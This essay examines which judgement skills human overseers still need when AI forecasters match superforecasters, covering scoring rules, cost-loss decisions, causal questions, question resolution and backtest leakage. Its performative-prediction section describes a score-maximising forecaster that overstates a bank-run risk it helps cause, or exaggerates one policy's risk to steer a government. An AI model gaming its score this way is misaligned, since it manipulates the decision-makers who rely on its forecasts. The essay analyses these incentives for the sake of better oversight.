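# Which epistemic skills human overseers still need when AI forecasts are better than their own

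## What AI forecasts are, how good they are, and what is left for an overseer to do

An AI forecaster is an AI system, usually a language model with search tools, that takes a question about the future and returns a probability. During 2026 the best of these systems caught up with the best human forecasters on the kinds of question used in forecasting tournaments, and several start-ups now sell them. The overseer is the person who receives the probability, must decide whether and how to act on it, and answers for the result. Most overseers are probably worse at forecasting than the system they consult. Some of the judgement they built up over their careers is therefore redundant, but some matters more than before, and it takes care to tell which.

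The human standard in these comparisons goes back to the psychologist Philip Tetlock. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) describes his research. In the 1980s, Tetlock noticed that eminent Cold War analysts disagreed about fundamentals, and he began collecting expert predictions that events could prove right or wrong. The resulting book, published in 2005, reported that the specialists had barely beaten chance. A second book, in 2015, described a small group who did much better, whom Tetlock called superforecasters.

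Suppose an official runs a country's winter gas supply. One pipeline carries much of the gas, and it crosses a region where fighting may resume. The official can buy a reserve contract for €40 million, which is wasted if the pipeline keeps running. If the flow stops and there is no reserve, the damage comes to about €500 million. The official asks an AI forecaster for the probability that the flow will stop for more than fourteen days before 31 March, and five minutes later it returns 7%.

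If the reserve would prevent all of the damage, it is worth buying when the probability is above 8% (€40 million divided by €500 million). A change in the forecast from 7% to 9% would therefore lead the official to buy it. The official is invented, but people already receive forecasts like this one. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) lists probabilities from three AI forecasting companies (Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch) alongside those of human experts, with the reasoning that each system supplied.

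### How an AI forecaster arrives at a number

The 7% figure comes from a real run, in which Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, asked FutureSearch's system how likely the rate of colds was to halve by 2040. Within two minutes the system had read 16 websites and started three subagents, which are copies of the model with their own research tasks. After five minutes it returned 7%, with four reasons and 212 sources, at a cost of $8. Preseen's system gave 8.8% on the same question, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%, depending on how one interpreted an ambiguity in the wording. Alexander found the agreement reassuring, and it is for a reader who is curious about colds, but an official with a threshold of 8% would make opposite decisions at 7% and 8.8%.

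Most of these systems start from a general-purpose language model. The developer writes a scaffold around it, a program that guides the model through a long research process. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, by the Forecasting Research Institute, describes the scaffold of Cassi AI, one of the strongest entrants on the institute's benchmark. The program breaks the question into sub-questions, writes search queries, fetches recent text and discards anything outdated or irrelevant. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reads their reasoning and decides the final forecast.

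The reasoning step can be simple. Metaculus, a forecasting website that runs tournaments for people and bots, publishes the prompt its own bots use. Before giving a probability, the model has to write down how much time remains, what the outcome would be if nothing changed, one scenario that ends in No, and one that ends in Yes. The prompt also includes the advice that good forecasters favour the status quo, because the world mostly changes slowly. Since any single run can be wrong, many developers run the model several times, or use several models, and take the average or median forecast.

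AI forecasters' advantage over people is mostly that they can do more research in the same time. De Neufville (2026), a forecaster who works with Preseen, estimates in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that a language model does in half an hour the research that would take a person a week. For one tournament question, Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. De Neufville used to think that hard-to-quantify judgement was central to forecasting, but now suspects that people often rely on it because the full analysis would take too long.

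### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score is the usual way to compare forecasters on yes-or-no questions. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. The forecast of a 7% chance that the pipeline will stop scores 0.07², or 0.0049, if the pipeline keeps running and 0.93², or 0.8649, if it stops. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25 whatever happens.

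The squaring has a purpose. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of an event is *q* but reports *p*. The score to expect is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The second term does not depend on *p*, and the first is smallest when *p* equals *q*, so a forecaster who wants a good score should report what it believes. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. The unsquared gap is not a proper scoring rule. Under it, a forecaster who believes the probability is 7% should expect a score of 0.07 + 0.86*p*, which is lowest at *p* = 0, so its best report is 0% and the official would never learn that there was a risk.

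A forecaster is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that events it gives a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. Calibration is good, but a calibrated forecaster can still be nearly useless. Imagine a hundred decisions like the gas official's, in seven of which the flow stops, and two perfectly calibrated forecasters. The constant forecaster knows only the base rate (how often such events have happened in comparable past cases), so it says 7% every time. The sorting forecaster can tell risky winters from safe ones.

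| | Constant forecaster | Sorting forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | 7% on all 100 | 30% on 20, 1.25% on 80 |
| Stoppages | 7 | 6 among the 20, 1 among the 80 |
| Brier score | 0.065 | 0.052 |
| Official's total cost, buying above 8% | €3.5 billion | €1.3 billion |

With the constant forecaster, the official never buys the reserve and pays for seven stoppages, which costs almost as much as the €4 billion needed to buy the reserve every time. With the sorting forecaster, the official buys twenty reserves and has one stoppage. Yet the two Brier scores differ by only 0.013, which would look negligible on a leaderboard. So when the official sees 7%, it matters a good deal whether the number reflects something about this winter or only how often pipelines stop, and calibration doesn't show which.

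### Where AI forecasters stand at the end of 2026

Metaculus runs the most direct comparison between AI and professional forecasters. Each season, ten professionals answer some of the same questions as the bots, which cannot see the professionals' answers. Metaculus then pools the ten professionals into one team and the ten best bots into another. A head-to-head score of 0 means the teams were equally accurate, and a negative score means the bots did worse. The bot team scored −11.3 in the third quarter of 2024 and −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, so it showed no sign of catching up over that year. In spring 2026 it scored −1.25.

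The latest result, for summer 2026, is −0.26. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives a p-value of 0.935, which means that two equally good teams would show a gap at least this large about 94 times in 100. The professionals have kept more of their lead as individuals, but that lead is shrinking too. Nine of the ten beat every individual bot in spring, and four of the ten did in summer.

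The Metaculus Cup is a looser contest, open to anyone, with about fifty questions a season. Humans took the first two places in spring 2026, and Preseen's bot came third. In July, according to Alexander, forecasters on Metaculus put the chance of a bot winning the summer Cup at 15%. A bot did win, and Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported it in September as the first win by an AI. The 15% forecast gets a poor Brier score of 0.72, but that does not make it a bad forecast, since events with a 15% chance do sometimes happen.

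In July 2026, Cassi's system and entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were announced to be statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark. By October, Harford reports, the typical superforecaster scored 68.9 on the benchmark's index and the best AI scored 68.8. Both are far below the 100 that perfect foresight would score, and answering 50% to everything gets 50. A forecaster could score 68.9 by giving 68.9% to every event that happened and 31.1% to every event that didn't, which works out to a Brier score of about 0.097.

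These comparisons have statistical limits. Most obviously, ForecastBench's superforecasters made their predictions in 2024 and answered different questions from the AIs. Few officials are superforecasters, so the gap between the best AI and ordinary people matters more for the gas official. Ordinary people average 62.8 on the same index, six points below the best AI.

### Whether AI will go far beyond the best humans

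The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will change the world gradually. In the passage that Alexander quotes, they predict that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly humans working in teams, and especially teams with simple automated tools. They reason that much of the error in such forecasts is irreducible because the events are partly random, and that trained people are already close to the best possible accuracy.

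Let *q* now stand for the best probability that anyone could give on the available evidence. The expected Brier score of a forecast *p* is then (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). Skill can shrink the first term to zero but cannot reduce the second. Narayanan and Kapoor in effect claim that the first term is already small for the best human teams.

Nobody knows how little room AI has to improve on the best human forecasters. Daniel Reeves sides with those who think there is little, citing a 2010 study he co-authored, which found that prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3–6% on sports results and film receipts. Alexander replies in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026) that organisers design sport to be unpredictable. Smart forecasters improved on constant guesses of 50% by 0.04 Brier points in the sports data, while professionals on Metaculus improve on them by 0.13.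 This shows that geopolitics is more predictable than football, but not how much more there is to predict, and Alexander gives only 70–30 odds that AI will go far past the best humans.

The same essay estimates how far AI could surpass very good human forecasters, by analogy with earlier advances such as chess computers. If a market of those forecasters priced an event at 50%, and the event was in fact going to happen, the best possible AI would on average give it between 54% and 62%. Even a shift this small can matter, because an equal shift in the odds would move the gas official's 7% to between 8.1% and 10.9%, and the official would then buy the reserve.

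The prediction would fail only if a bot team beat a team of professionals on geopolitical questions over several seasons, by a margin that luck cannot explain, with the professionals free to use ordinary software. No result so far comes close to that. In the Cup, individuals compete against each other on a mix of topics. ForecastBench's human baseline consists of superforecasters who worked largely alone. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* criticizes this, and the point is fair, though the company has an interest because it sells superforecasters' services. In Metaculus's team contest, the bots are still slightly behind. If they stay there while the underlying models keep improving, Narayanan and Kapoor will look right. In July 2026, Alexander expected a good idea of the answer within a year and a decisive answer within two.

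### What "outperforms" can mean

People who say that AI outperforms human forecasters may mean that it is better on average. Leaderboards measure average performance, and this is the claim that the 2026 results come closest to supporting. But an average is little guide to who will do better on any one question. In the spring contest on Metaculus, the professionals scored better on 64% of the questions, but the bots nearly made up the difference because they won many of the others by larger margins.

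AI forecasts are not yet better on every kind of question, or at least have not been shown to be. In spring the bots were ahead on questions that asked for a number and behind on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, though the samples were small. They seem to do well in finance. In *I tested an AI startup that claimed it could beat Wall Street*, Roberts (2026) found that the start-up's earnings forecasts beat the analysts' estimates 40 times out of 50.

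AI systems find conditional questions harder, and an official choosing between policies needs answers to such questions, for example how much the risk of a stoppage would fall if the government paid higher transit fees. According to Alexander's later essay *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute found in about late 2025 that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander consulted believe that the systems still trail top superforecasters on conditional questions. AI systems and human superforecasters also both have trouble predicting the speed of AI progress. In summer 2026, both gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and Alexander counts this among the field's failures.

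The strongest claim, that AI alone is better than AI and a human together, does not follow from the other two. A weaker forecaster can still improve a stronger one's forecasts if the two go wrong on different questions (low error correlation). Among Metaculus's bots in spring, the best one alone scored −4.51 against the professionals, while teams of two to ten scored around −2. Much larger teams did worse than these small ones because the extra bots were too weak to help. Experiments are needed to find out whether adding a human overseer helps, like adding a few bots, or hurts, like adding many weak ones. The official should rule out adjusting the 7% only if the strongest claim is true.

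### Which skills an overseer must keep

Even if a forecaster outperformed people in all these ways, the gas official would still have to decide what length of stoppage matters (here, fourteen days) and estimate the damage it would do (€500 million). De Neufville thinks using forecasts may now be harder than producing them, because a decision-maker also needs to know why an event is likely and what would make it less likely.

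Overseers may also be tempted to dismiss a forecast because they don't like it. Alexander asked two AI forecasters how likely the US and China were to sign a treaty to slow down AI, a cause Alexander's own movement was putting a lot of money and energy into. They gave 1% and 2.2%. Alexander dismissed the numbers because the question was outside what such systems are probably good at, and admitted that this was "a bad look" in an essay about other people's failure to trust them. That reason may well have been sound, but to the person doing it, recognizing a real gap in a forecaster's competence feels much the same as not wanting to hear the answer.

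A feeling of competence is therefore a poor guide to which skills are worth the effort of keeping. A skill should meet three conditions: decisions go wrong without it, the forecaster cannot supply it, and people demonstrably have it or can learn it.

Looking up base rates matters a great deal, but it fails the second condition because the machine does it faster and more thoroughly. Resistance to alarming news is harder to judge. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, according to Good Judgment, futures markets began to price in an end to the Federal Reserve's interest-rate rises. Good Judgment's superforecasters barely changed their forecasts, and they were right. An AI forecaster that relies on market prices, as one did in a *Financial Times* test on interest-rate decisions, would have moved with the market. So the skill matters, and at least some AI forecasters lack it, though a developer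 might fix that by changing the system's inputs. On the third condition, the evidence covers only superforecasters, and nothing in it suggests that a gas official would have stayed as steady.

The third condition is the easiest to forget. If decisions go wrong without a skill that neither the machine nor the overseer has, telling the overseer to exercise judgement achieves nothing. The institution has to protect itself in some other way, such as by leaving a wider safety margin or making a decision it can reverse.

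## Asking the right question and establishing what happened

The gas official asked for the probability that the flow would stop for more than fourteen days before 31 March. That question has an event, a threshold and a date, but it doesn't name the source that will settle the answer. People could also disagree about what counts, because the flow might fall to a trickle without stopping, or stop for ten days, restart for one and stop for ten more. A tighter version would be "Will the grid operator's daily data show less than 10% of the contracted flow on at least fifteen consecutive days, all before 31 March?" It would also need a rule for settling the question if the operator stops publishing.

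Forecasters use "resolution" to mean settling a question under its stated criteria. In their survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) treat the resolution criterion and date as part of the forecasting task, because without them there is nothing definite to put a probability on.

A precise question can still be the wrong one. The official might have asked whether *fighting* would stop the flow, which has a clear enough answer, but a landslide that broke the pipe would leave homes just as cold. One way to check a question is to imagine it resolving Yes in a winter when nobody needed the reserve, or No in a winter when people went without heating. If either is easy to imagine, the question should be reworded.

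The common-cold test in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* shows how much a forecast can depend on the wording of the question. The human superforecaster's answer about halving the rate of colds ranged from 5% to 10% because the wording was ambiguous. Alexander does not say what the ambiguity was, but elsewhere in the essay he mentions one candidate: the total number of colds could halve, or the number of people who catch one in a given year. If colds strike at random and the average person has two a year, about 86% of people catch at least one. Halving the total would lower that only to 63%, and halving the number of people who catch a cold would require the total to fall by 72%. A project that halved the total would therefore succeed on the first reading and fail on the second.

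FutureSearch's system listed a second problem with the question among its reasons for answering 7%. The US has no routine count of colds across the whole population, and the pandemic distorted the figures for 2020–2026, so people may be unable to verify a halving even if it happens. The answer may therefore be low partly because of gaps in disease surveillance, which matter little to a donor who wants fewer colds.

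AI is already good at drafting forecasting questions. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at FutureSearch that turned 2,500 texts, mostly news articles, into 14,073 draft questions. Other AI agents then checked each draft for quality, ambiguity and whether anyone could resolve it, which left 1,499. An expert who resolved 100 of these by hand found three that needed annulling. This led to an estimate that about 4% of the questions were unsound, compared with a historical rate of about 8% on Metaculus, where people write them. Other expert forecasters were harsher and rejected 12 of 149 as ambiguous or otherwise flawed. Even so, the gas official can probably leave the drafting to a machine. Alexander suggests a prompt that tells the AI to rewrite a badly formed question and check the new version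 with the user before continuing. The official has to review that version carefully, because the AI can't tell which worry prompted the question unless somebody describes it.

### When a forecast should change the decision

A question is worth asking only if some plausible answer would change what the official does. Let *C* be the cost of a precaution and *L* the loss that it would prevent. Taking the precaution costs *C* for certain. Going without costs *L* with probability *p*, or *pL* on average. The precaution is therefore worth taking when

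*p* > *C*/*L*.

This is the cost-loss rule, and it produced the 8% threshold for the gas reserve. Suppose the official can also keep an old storage site on standby for €2 million, which would prevent €50 million of damage in one region. The threshold for this decision is 2/50, or 4%. The official should spend the money if the forecast is 5%, because the expected loss is €2.5 million, but not if it is 3%, because the expected loss is only €1.5 million. Most people would take both forecasts to mean "unlikely", yet they lead to opposite actions, while forecasts of 20% and 60% lead to the same one.

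*L* has to include only the loss that the precaution would prevent. If the storage site could cover only half the shortfall, *L* would be €25 million and the threshold would double to 8%.

An official who follows the rule will often pay for a precaution that turns out to be unnecessary. The rule is justified by its results over many decisions. If the official faces a hundred such choices at a calibrated 5%, five of the events happen. Without precautions, those five would cost €250 million, while taking every precaution would cost €200 million. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, proves a general version: the policy with the highest expected value delivers the highest total value, provided that the forecasts are calibrated within each group of decisions that have the same stakes. A forecaster whose numbers are too low when the stakes are large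 and too high when they are small could look calibrated overall and still lead the official to lose money.

The forecaster can't settle *C* and *L*, because they are partly value judgements. An AI can estimate the price of gas and the output that factories would lose, and look up what governments have paid in the past to prevent a death. But these figures don't determine how much a week in an unheated flat should count, or whether to count damage in a neighbouring country. Somebody has to make those choices and defend them. Suppose the €50 million covers only lost output, and the official decides that the hardship to households is equally bad. The threshold then halves to 2%, so a forecast of 3% is now a reason to act, though nothing about the pipeline has changed.

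Defining the event involves similar judgements. Höltgen's example is how much rain still counts as "no rain". The official's limit of fourteen days is also a judgement. With a limit of seven days, the probability of the event would be higher and the average loss smaller.

### Asking what an action would do

The reserve and the storage site limit the damage from a stoppage. The official might also be able to make a stoppage less likely, for instance by paying higher transit fees. A correct answer to the natural question, "What is the probability of a stoppage, given that we pay higher fees?", can mislead the official about whether higher fees would reduce the risk.

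Suppose the region is tense in 30% of winters and calm in the rest, and that higher fees cut the risk of a stoppage by a quarter in both kinds of winter. Governments mostly pay the higher fees when they are worried, in 80% of tense winters and 10% of calm ones.

| | Risk in a tense winter | Risk in a calm winter | Risk among winters when governments choose this | Risk if governments always chose this |
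|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher fees | 15% | 3% | 12.3% | 6.6% |
| Ordinary fees | 20% | 4% | 5.4% | 8.8% |

A forecaster that takes the question literally should answer 12.3% with the fees and 5.4% without them. Both numbers would be perfectly calibrated. The fees cut the risk by a quarter, but the official would conclude from these numbers that they more than double it. Tension makes governments pay and also makes stoppages likely, which statisticians call confounding. They write the quantity the question literally asks for as P(*Y* | *X*) and the one the official needs as P(*Y* | do(*X*)).

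The problem arises because a choice reveals information. If the forecaster already has the information that the winter is tense, the payment adds nothing, and the forecaster will correctly compare 15% with 20%. The official should therefore give it all the information that bears on the decision, including intelligence that isn't public.

People who work on prediction markets have argued about this for years, because the economist Robin Hanson proposed futarchy, a system that uses markets to choose policies. Traders would bet on how well each policy would turn out, and get their money back on policies that nobody adopted. Dynomight (2025) objects in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that such prices reveal P(*Y* | *X*), and that letting the market make the decision does not help. Suppose coin A lands heads 60% of the time, while coin B is a trick coin with a 59% chance of always landing heads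 and a 41% chance of always landing tails. A contract on either coin pays $1 for heads, but the organiser flips only the coin with the higher price and refunds bets on the other. If the truth about B is likely to come out before trading closes, people who buy B can expect to win if it always lands heads and to get refunds if it always lands tails, because its price would collapse. A contract on B is then worth nearly $1, even though A is the better coin.

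*Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* reports that traders bid coin B up to 90% when a user of the forecasting site Manifold set up this market. It calls the set-up artificial because real policies rarely come with exact odds and a scheduled revelation. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that the prices are badly biased in this case, but says the bias arises only when traders set a price, then information arrives, and then someone decides. The remedies are to let insiders trade, to announce the time of the decision just beforehand, to make some decisions at random, or to offer "wait" as one of the options.

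The two sides mostly agree about the arithmetic but disagree about how easily a real institution can keep new information from arriving between the price and the decision. The gas official gets fresh reports from the region every morning, so this would be difficult without something like Hanson's "wait" option. Dynomight's advice to treat conditional prices like observational statistics, as one piece of evidence to weigh sceptically, seems right for anyone who hasn't taken such precautions.

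An AI forecaster has an advantage here because it has no bets to refund. The official can ask it the causal question directly, and FutureSearch added a feature for this after seeing a draft of Alexander's essay. One clear way to ask is to treat the decision as random: "Suppose a coin toss on 1 December determines whether we pay higher fees. How likely is a stoppage if we pay, and how likely if we don't?" The coin toss is unrelated to conditions in the region, so the two answers should differ only by the effect of the fees.

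However, nobody can fully score the reply, because the government either pays or doesn't, and the forecast for the option it didn't choose can't be checked. In late 2025, AI systems were weaker on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and the official has even less of a track record to go on for causal questions.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A forecast can itself affect the outcome. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call such predictions performative and give the example of a bank that predicts a borrower will probably default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. A forecast can also make the outcome it predicts less likely. If a published forecast of a gas stoppage brings mediators to the region, the gas may keep flowing as a result.

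The Brier score rewards honest reports when the forecast can't affect the event. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, show that this breaks down when it can. In one of their examples a newspaper's AI publishes the probability *p* of a run on a bank, and readers use it to decide whether to withdraw their money. The real risk of a run then becomes

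*p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9).

Three forecasts match the risk they create: 10%, 60% and 90%. Mathematicians call these fixed points. The bank probably survives if the forecaster publishes 10% and probably fails if it publishes 90%, and the forecaster is equally honest in both cases.

Publishing 100% gives the best expected Brier score, better than any of the three. Publishing 10% gives an expected score of 0.09, whereas publishing 100% raises the risk of a run to 94.6% and gives 0.054, because a nearly certain event is easier to predict. A forecaster optimising only its score would therefore announce that a bank run was certain. It would overstate the risk by about five percentage points, and it would have caused most of that risk itself.

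Oesterheld and colleagues find that this is typical. Under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest, and errors above 5–10% were common in their simple simulations. For yes-or-no questions, a designer can build a scoring rule that keeps the error as small as desired, but only by making accuracy matter enormously more at some probabilities than at others. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee an arbitrarily small error.

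These results describe an incentive, and whether real AI forecasters respond to it depends on how developers train them. Training on questions that have already resolved gives no reward for steering events, since the system's answers can't change the past. The risk arises if developers train or select systems by their scores on live forecasts that people act on.

Good calibration doesn't rule the problem out. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a forecaster can always make calibrated forecasts, no matter how they influence events, but that these forecasts may explain none of the variation in what happens. The official would again have something like the constant forecaster, which gave the same 7% every winter.

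When wording a question, the official should therefore think about who will see the answer and what they might do. The reserve contract is an easy case because buying gas does nothing to stop the fighting. As long as the forecast stays inside the ministry, the official can take the 7% at face value. The transit fees are a harder case because the government would pay them in response to the forecast.

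The official can avoid this problem by asking for a separate forecast for each response. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) illustrates this with a deliberately simple model of Covid. The government imposes social distancing if the forecast probability of many cases is above 50%, and distancing always works. A high forecast therefore leads to few cases and a low one to many, so no single forecast can be right. The pair "many cases without distancing, few with it" is right whatever the government does. The official would ask for the risk of a stoppage if the government takes no step beyond those already announced, and the risk if it pays the higher fees.

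This works only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the government's response, and nothing else influences both the response and the outcome. The first condition fails if the militia commanders also read the forecast. The second fails if there is confounding, so the coin-toss wording is useful here too. Boeken and colleagues show that even when both conditions hold, ordinary proper scoring rules can reward inaccurate forecasts. The government chooses its response after seeing the forecasts for both options, and only the forecast for the chosen option is scored. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate the risk of one option to push the government towards the other, if the other is easier to predict.

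### Establishing what happened

After the date has passed, somebody has to decide how the question resolves. In 2025 traders on the prediction market Polymarket traded more than $200 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July. He then wore a dark jacket, shirt and trousers to a NATO summit. Some traders called this a suit, while others said it wasn't one because it lacked a tie or wasn't a matching set. Polymarket sends such disputes to a vote among holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA. They ruled that it was not a suit, and many traders were furious.

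*Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) tested whether AI could replace the voters. On 259 disputed questions, the best model agreed with the final ruling 89.58% of the time. This measures agreement with the voters, who may have been wrong. The models were much worse at predicting which questions traders would dispute. Given a question's wording and dates, the best model was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. But Wen and colleagues think most disputes come from conflicting reports and unexpected events, which even the most careful wording cannot rule out. The official should name someone in advance with the authority to decide such cases.

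Most questions are less contentious, and AI resolves them fairly well. Bosse and colleagues had three copies of an AI agent look up each answer, with a different model as tiebreaker. Checked against the expert's 100 careful resolutions, the system got two answers wrong and failed to annul two questions that it should have. They put its error rate at about 5%, though with such a small sample it could be anywhere from 1.6% to 9.8%.

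The system's weaknesses are more informative than the average. It had trouble with databases that require filling in a search form, and with proving that something obscure did not happen. One question was whether the US Treasury would add at least five people or entities linked to Venezuela to a sanctions list under particular executive orders. The main agents got it wrong, because finding no news of an event is weak evidence when newspapers would have given it little coverage. Those agents were also reluctant to annul questions, and would have annulled none of the 1,499 without the tiebreaker.

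*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) reports worse results from smaller and older models, which read the results of one search instead of browsing freely. On 1,189 questions from the prediction market Kalshi, the best method, a confidence-weighted vote among three models, was right 83.43% of the time. Accuracy fell to about 76% when the models debated, because some gave up correct answers when confident models disagreed. But when all three agreed with high confidence, which happened on 47% of questions, they were right 97.87% of the time. This suggests that AI could resolve the questions on which independent runs agree and people could resolve the rest. An overseer with few questions may be able to resolve them all by hand. Doing this carefully, with AI assistance, took Bosse and colleagues' expert an average of 13 minutes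 per question, so fifty questions a year would take about eleven hours.

Whoever resolves the questions should be independent of the forecaster. Suppose a vendor shows the official a hundred past questions on which its system forecast 3%. Six of the events happened, but three of them left traces only in a database that the system can't search, so the system, which resolved the questions itself, recorded them as No. With three recorded events in a hundred, it looks perfectly calibrated. When the system next forecasts 3%, the official leaves the storage site closed because the threshold for opening it is 4%, even though events that the system forecast at 3% have actually happened 6% of the time.

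This can happen even if the vendor hasn't cheated. A system that missed a development when forecasting is likely to miss it again when resolving the question, and a fabricated report can mislead it both times. Using a different AI model to resolve it helps less than one might hope. The errors of Kota's three models, which came from different companies, had correlations of 0.53 to 0.69, though some of this may be because all three read the same search results.

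A person with a stake in the answer is not independent either, including an official who overrode the forecast and wants to have been right. It is safer to give the question and the named source to a colleague who has seen neither the forecast nor the decision.

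## Reading a forecaster's track record

Suppose a vendor sends the gas official a record of 600 past forecasts with an average Brier score of 0.082. That looks better than the typical superforecaster's index on ForecastBench, which works out to about 0.097, but the official can't tell from the score alone whether the system is better than a superforecaster. The official first has to find out when the system made the forecasts, who chose the questions, what the vendor is comparing the score with, and whether 600 forecasts are enough.

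### Tests on past events

The most reliable way to test a forecaster is to ask it about events that haven't happened yet, wait, and score the answers. This can take months or years, so developers often run a backtest instead. They pick a past date, ask the system about events after that date, and try to stop it from using anything people learned later. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) describes several ways later information gets through anyway, a problem known as leakage.

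A question can reveal its own answer to a forecaster who knows that it has already resolved. If a time traveller from 2035 already knows whether people will find alien life before 2040, the answer must be yes, because nobody could be sure of a no until 2040. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one benchmark had resolved early in this way. In another, at least 10% were trivial for anyone who knew that they had already resolved.

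Search engines leak more. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) searched Google for information on 393 resolved Metaculus questions, restricting results to pages from before each question opened. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major information from after that date, and for 41%, a page revealed the answer. One question from 2021 asked whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. Google returned a 2016 article whose list of related stories mentioned a launch in December 2023.

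They then gave an AI model some of these pages and asked it to forecast. With pages free of later information, it had a Brier score of 0.242, hardly better than answering 50% every time. With the leaky pages it scored 0.108, which made a nearly useless forecaster look like a good one. The difference between the scores overstates the effect on a typical backtest, because they used only questions for which the search had revealed the answer.

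Even without a search engine, the model's training data may include the outcome. Developers publish a cutoff date for that data, but Paleka and colleagues warn that it is only approximate. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) reports that telling a model to ignore what it learned later fails because models can't reliably date their own knowledge.

A little leakage can greatly improve a forecaster's Brier score. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, model leakage as moving the forecast a fraction *w* of the way from its leak-free value to the true outcome. This multiplies the error by 1 − *w*, and because the Brier score squares the error, it multiplies the score by (1 − *w*)². With *w* = 0.5, the penalty falls by three-quarters. If the gas did stop, a leak-free forecast of 7% would score 0.865, but that much leakage would move the forecast to 53.5% and the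 score to 0.216.

Developers often check for leakage by comparing scores on questions from before and after the training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie show that this doesn't work. They tested five leading models only on questions that had resolved after their cutoffs, so none could have memorised an answer. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older questions, which is the pattern auditors take for leakage, because their training data was more relevant to the months just after the cutoff than to later ones. Zhang and Stadie prove that no analysis of the backtest scores alone can separate this legitimate advantage from leakage. Separating them requires outside information, such as the scores of a similar model with an earlier cutoff. With such information, they found no significant leakage in five models that would have looked suspicious under the usual check, so a backtest can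 still be useful when combined with outside information.

The official can't do this kind of audit, but can ask for forecasts that someone other than the vendor received and dated before the outcome. The Metaculus and ForecastBench results meet this standard. If the vendor has no such forecasts, the official can collect some. A hundred new questions would cost $800 at $8 each, the price of FutureSearch's forecast about colds.

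### Who chose the questions

In 400 of its 600 forecasts, the vendor gave the event a 3% chance. Someone who knew only the base rate of those events, and forecast 3% every time, would get a Brier score of 0.029 on them. The vendor's average is low mainly because most of its questions were this easy to score well on. Brier scores can be compared only between forecasters who answered the same questions, or after correcting for difficulty.

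A vendor can also improve its record by omitting topics the system did badly on, so the official should ask for every forecast the system made in a given period. A public benchmark prevents this, but its questions may not be much like the official's. Paleka and colleagues report that 3,220 of ForecastBench's 6,402 questions came from one database of armed conflict and followed a few templates. The prediction market Polymarket leans towards cryptocurrency prices and sport. Good Judgment, which takes its topics from decision-makers, complains that even ForecastBench's questions about real-world events include "Will Messi score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup?"

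Questions that a machine writes from old news articles can give away their answers, because newspapers mostly report things that happened, and in detail that nobody would have thought to ask about beforehand. One set included a question on whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Simple classifiers got more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions in that set right by exploiting such clues. Sets like this can also leave out reasonable questions. Newspapers stop writing about a company after it closes, so a set is unlikely to include a question about the company's revenue later that year, though someone could reasonably have asked it in advance.

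### What the comparison was

Metaculus has the cleaner comparison with people, since the professionals and the bots answer the same questions over the same months. It also chooses the ten bots for its team by their results on other questions, so a bot can't make the team through luck on the questions used in the comparison. But the spring questions covered subjects such as Tesla's deliveries and whether OpenAI would file to go public, and they all resolved by May. The results are weak evidence of how well the bots would answer questions about a pipeline in a war zone, and weaker still for a ten-year plan.

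ForecastBench's human forecasts are much older. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis with published code, reports that 39 superforecasters answered the benchmark's questions once, on 21 July 2024. Half of the questions come from prediction platforms. Of the platform questions the superforecasters answered, only 57 had resolved by August 2026. AI systems have answered up to 3,076 others.

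To compare the two groups, the Forecasting Research Institute subtracts the market's Brier score on each of these questions from the forecaster's. The superforecasters scored 0.0830 and the market scored 0.1003, so the superforecasters beat the market by 0.0173. Cassi's system beat it by 0.0220. These margins differ by less than 0.005, while the 95% interval around each is more than 0.03 wide.

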